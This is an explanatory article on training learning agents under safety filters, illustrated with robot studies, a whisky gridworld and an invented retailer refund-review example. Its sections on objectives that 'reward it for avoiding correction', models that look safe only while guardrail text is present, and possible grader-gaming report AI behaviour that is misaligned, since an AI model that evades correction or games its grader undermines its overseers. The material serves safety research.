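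The safer robots reached fewer goals because they tended to wait instead of squeezing through narrow gaps. But robots using the filter itself reached only 95% of goals in this setting, so there was little room to do better.

A theorem in the paper explains why small errors need not add up to a crash. If the trained policy never breaks a constraint by more than ν, and the robot starts in a safe position, then

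h ≥ −ν/α

at every later moment. With α = 1 per second and violations of up to 0.05 metres per second, a robot can intrude at most five centimetres into its safety margin, however long it runs. This simple form applies to robots that can change speed instantly. The robots in the table had to accelerate and brake, and for them the researchers relied on tests. The paper's bound on the probability of a collision also requires the synthetic states to cover the situations that the robots will meet. Crowds of 16 put more strain on that assumption than teams of three.

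The retailer could imitate this method by writing synthetic requests that resemble fraud and training its model on the correct rulings. Investigators could build the requests from confirmed frauds and confirmed honest claims, so that the correct ruling is known. The retailer should not simply ask its reviewers for the rulings. The robots' filter calculates its answers from known positions, but three-quarters of the reviewers' stops were wrong, and a model that copied them would learn to refuse honest customers.

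### Penalising corrections

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter steps in:

adjusted reward = reward − λ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

With λ = 1 and a limit of 0.5 metres per second, the penalty is 0.01 for proposing 0.6 and 2.25 for proposing 2, so the learning method can now distinguish the two proposals. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this on a small drone and found that penalties based on the squared size of the correction worked best. They warn that an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. They kept the filter in use in their own drone tests.

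The right penalty depends on where the filter sits in the training calculation. Developers can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic learns its effects from experience. They can also build it into the policy and calculate how a small change in each proposal would change the executed action. In the second arrangement, raising a proposal from 1 to 2 metres per second doesn't change the executed action, so the calculation gives no signal to lower the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in the second arrangement, but that with a suitable penalty this arrangement could match or beat the first.

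Penalties can also make an agent too cautious. Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with one that penalised both corrections and proximity to obstacles. In the three-robot setting, robots trained with both penalties still collided in 44% of runs and reached only 11.4% of their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the proximity penalty, since every route through a crowded space passes near something.

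If the retailer penalised the agent for each of the 400 stopped refunds, 300 of the penalties would be for correct proposals. The agent would learn to predict the reviewers' mistakes and turn down honest customers before a reviewer saw their requests.

### Which learning objectives ignore corrections

Some learning methods act as if the governing layer did not exist, while others take it into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, work out which do which. The usual mathematical model of trial-and-error learning consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They add one more element:

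P_A(a | π, s)

A governing layer can make the probability that action a is executed in state s differ from the probability that the agent's policy π chooses a. Without the layer, the two are equal. Langlois and Everitt call a decision process with such a layer a modified-action Markov decision process.

One test uses a small grid with a goal and a bottle of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the whisky is worth 5 points and reaching the goal is worth 50. After a drink, each of the agent's moves has a 60% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the agent then earns an average of only 20 points.

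- **Q-learning** values an action by adding its reward to the value of the best next action. It assumes that the agent will get to take that next action, so it values drinking at 5 + 50 = 55.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that was really executed. It values drinking at 5 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 37.

Walking past the whisky is worth 50, so Q-learning drinks it and empirical Sarsa does not. The trained agents in the experiment did the same. Virtual Sarsa, a variant that uses the next action its own policy would have chosen, also drank the whisky. An evolutionary method that judged whole policies by their total reward walked past it.

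The proofs show that, in general, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa settle on the policy that would be best if nothing modified their actions, while methods that maximise total reward adapt fully to the modifications. Empirical Sarsa takes later modifications into account but ignores any change to the action it is choosing now.

An agent that ignores corrections is useful if the layer will later be removed, because the agent has not learned to rely on it, while an agent that adapts to corrections can earn more reward if the layer is permanent. When choosing a learning method, developers should consider that some objectives that lead an agent to adapt also reward it for avoiding correction.

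Whether the log stores the proposed or the executed action can reverse the result. Q-learning ignores modifications only if it learns from the executed action. If it learns from the proposed action, the random moves look like an ordinary effect of drinking, and it learns to avoid the whisky. For the retailer, a model trained on executed actions would estimate what happens when a $240 refund is paid, whereas one trained on proposals would estimate what happens when a $240 refund goes to a reviewer.

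These proofs apply only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and each action it tries is executed. A governing layer that always blocks an action breaks this condition, just as it breaks the overlap condition in off-policy evaluation.

### When the same filter stays in place

These problems arise mainly when an operator removes or changes the filter. If it stays the same, training with it need not reduce performance at all, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which meets two conditions:

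1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action is safe.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

An action is safe here if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible reward when trained with the filter, then it also comes within ε of the best reward any safe policy could earn when it is run through the same filter.

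The first condition ensures that everything the agent does through the filter is safe, so the agent can't earn more than the best safe policy. The second ensures that the filter never interferes with that policy, so the agent could learn it. The best result with the filter is therefore the same as if the agent had known all the safety rules from the start.

The theorem is compatible with the robot collisions. A robot that always proposes driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second can be optimal under the theorem, because the filter always slows it down. The proof covers the combined behaviour of the robot and filter, so the robot's own proposals may still be dangerous.

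Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each. One filter simulated what would happen after each proposed action and checked that the car could still stop safely, and it allowed no safety violations. A second filter relied on a neural network's estimate of danger and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the car's final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

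The retailer's reviewers meet neither condition. They let 12 fraudulent refunds through and stopped 300 honest ones, and training the agent cannot get those 300 paid unless the reviewers' rulings change. The theorem also requires a filter that doesn't change over time, but reviewers change their habits. It therefore gives the retailer no guarantee. It still supports training and running the agent under the same layer, and making that layer no stricter than necessary.

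### Guardrail text and language models

A governing layer for a language model can be as simple as a safety instruction in its prompt. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has such an instruction during training but not afterwards. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that anyone can download, with an instruction to decide whether a request was safe, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. They removed the instruction for testing because they could not rely on people who download the model to include it.

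They tried three training methods, all with the text present. Evolution strategies (ES) makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model at each step, scores their answers, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. ESPG does the same but also pulls the model back towards its original weights. GRPO, a widely used method, generates eight answers to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

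The test used 200 harmful requests without the guardrail text, and each model answered every request eight times.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 15.4% | |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |
| ES | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |

Without the text, the GRPO model was almost exactly as unsafe as before training, although its scores suggested it would be much safer. It had the highest average reward in training, at 0.855, compared with 0.78 to 0.79 for the other two. On separate requests with the text present, its score rose from 0.845 after 50 steps to 0.906 after 150. The test used the 150-step version.

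The text may have hidden the behaviour that GRPO needed to learn from. GRPO calculates the training signal for answer k roughly as

(reward of answer k − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If the text makes the model refuse all eight times, every answer gets the same reward and the signal for each is zero. The model then learns nothing from that request, although it might have answered dangerously without the text. Latif and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure to learn from a set of only 30 requests to this. They later used 1,000 requests but did not report how many groups of eight answers still had identical scores.

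The comparison between ES and ESPG is more informative because the two runs differed only in the pull towards the original weights. ESPG gave 3.8 percentage points fewer unsafe responses than ES. Staying close to the original model apparently helped the improvement carry over, but the researchers did not test why.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of removing the text, because the requests and the settings for generating answers also changed between the checks with the text and the final test. Each method had only one training run, and GRPO used different training requests from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 graded both training and testing, so the trained models may have learned to satisfy that particular grader. The study didn't measure whether ESPG made the model refuse more harmless requests.

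The retailer controls its own prompt, so it can keep its safety text. It should still measure what the agent does without the text, because a later edit might accidentally remove or weaken it.

### Choices for the retailer

The safest choice is to keep the review and train the new model with it in place. The review also turns away 300 honest customers, so the retailer has a good reason to improve it, but the retailer's ordinary records can't show that the review is unnecessary.

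The retailer can also choose whether each model learns from the proposed action or the executed one, because the log keeps them in separate fields. If the log held only the $240 paid for the coat, a model could safely copy the payment, but nobody would know from the log that the old agent had proposed $900.

The 400 stopped refunds need their own label because every simple way of treating them gives the wrong fraud rate for large refunds.

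| How the training data treats the 400 stopped refunds | Apparent fraud rate above $200 |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 12 / 600 = 2.0% |
| Counts them as genuine, because nobody reported fraud | 12 / 1,000 = 1.2% |
| Counts them as fraudulent, because a reviewer stopped them | 412 / 1,000 = 41.2% |
| True rate, known only in the invented example | 112 / 1,000 = 11.2% |

The retailer should mark these refunds as "blocked, outcome unknown" and estimate their fraud rate from other evidence, such as randomised release.

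The retailer should run the agent without review only in simulation, on invented requests with known answers. Suppose the agent proposes to pay 60 of 100 invented large frauds. Reviewers currently catch 89% of the large frauds that reach them (100 of 112), so at that rate they would miss only about six of the 60, and the agent would look safe. Without review, the retailer would pay all 60.

Any change to the layer calls for new tests, even one that makes it stricter. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments, a drone trained without a filter followed its course poorly once they added one, because the filter kept interrupting movements the drone had learned. Loosening the layer is more dangerous. If the retailer raised its review threshold from $200 to $300, it would pay 150 refunds a month that its reviewers now stop. A model trained on the paid refunds would predict that 2% of these,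 or three, are fraudulent. If these refunds are as risky as the others that reviewers stop, about 38 will be fraudulent.
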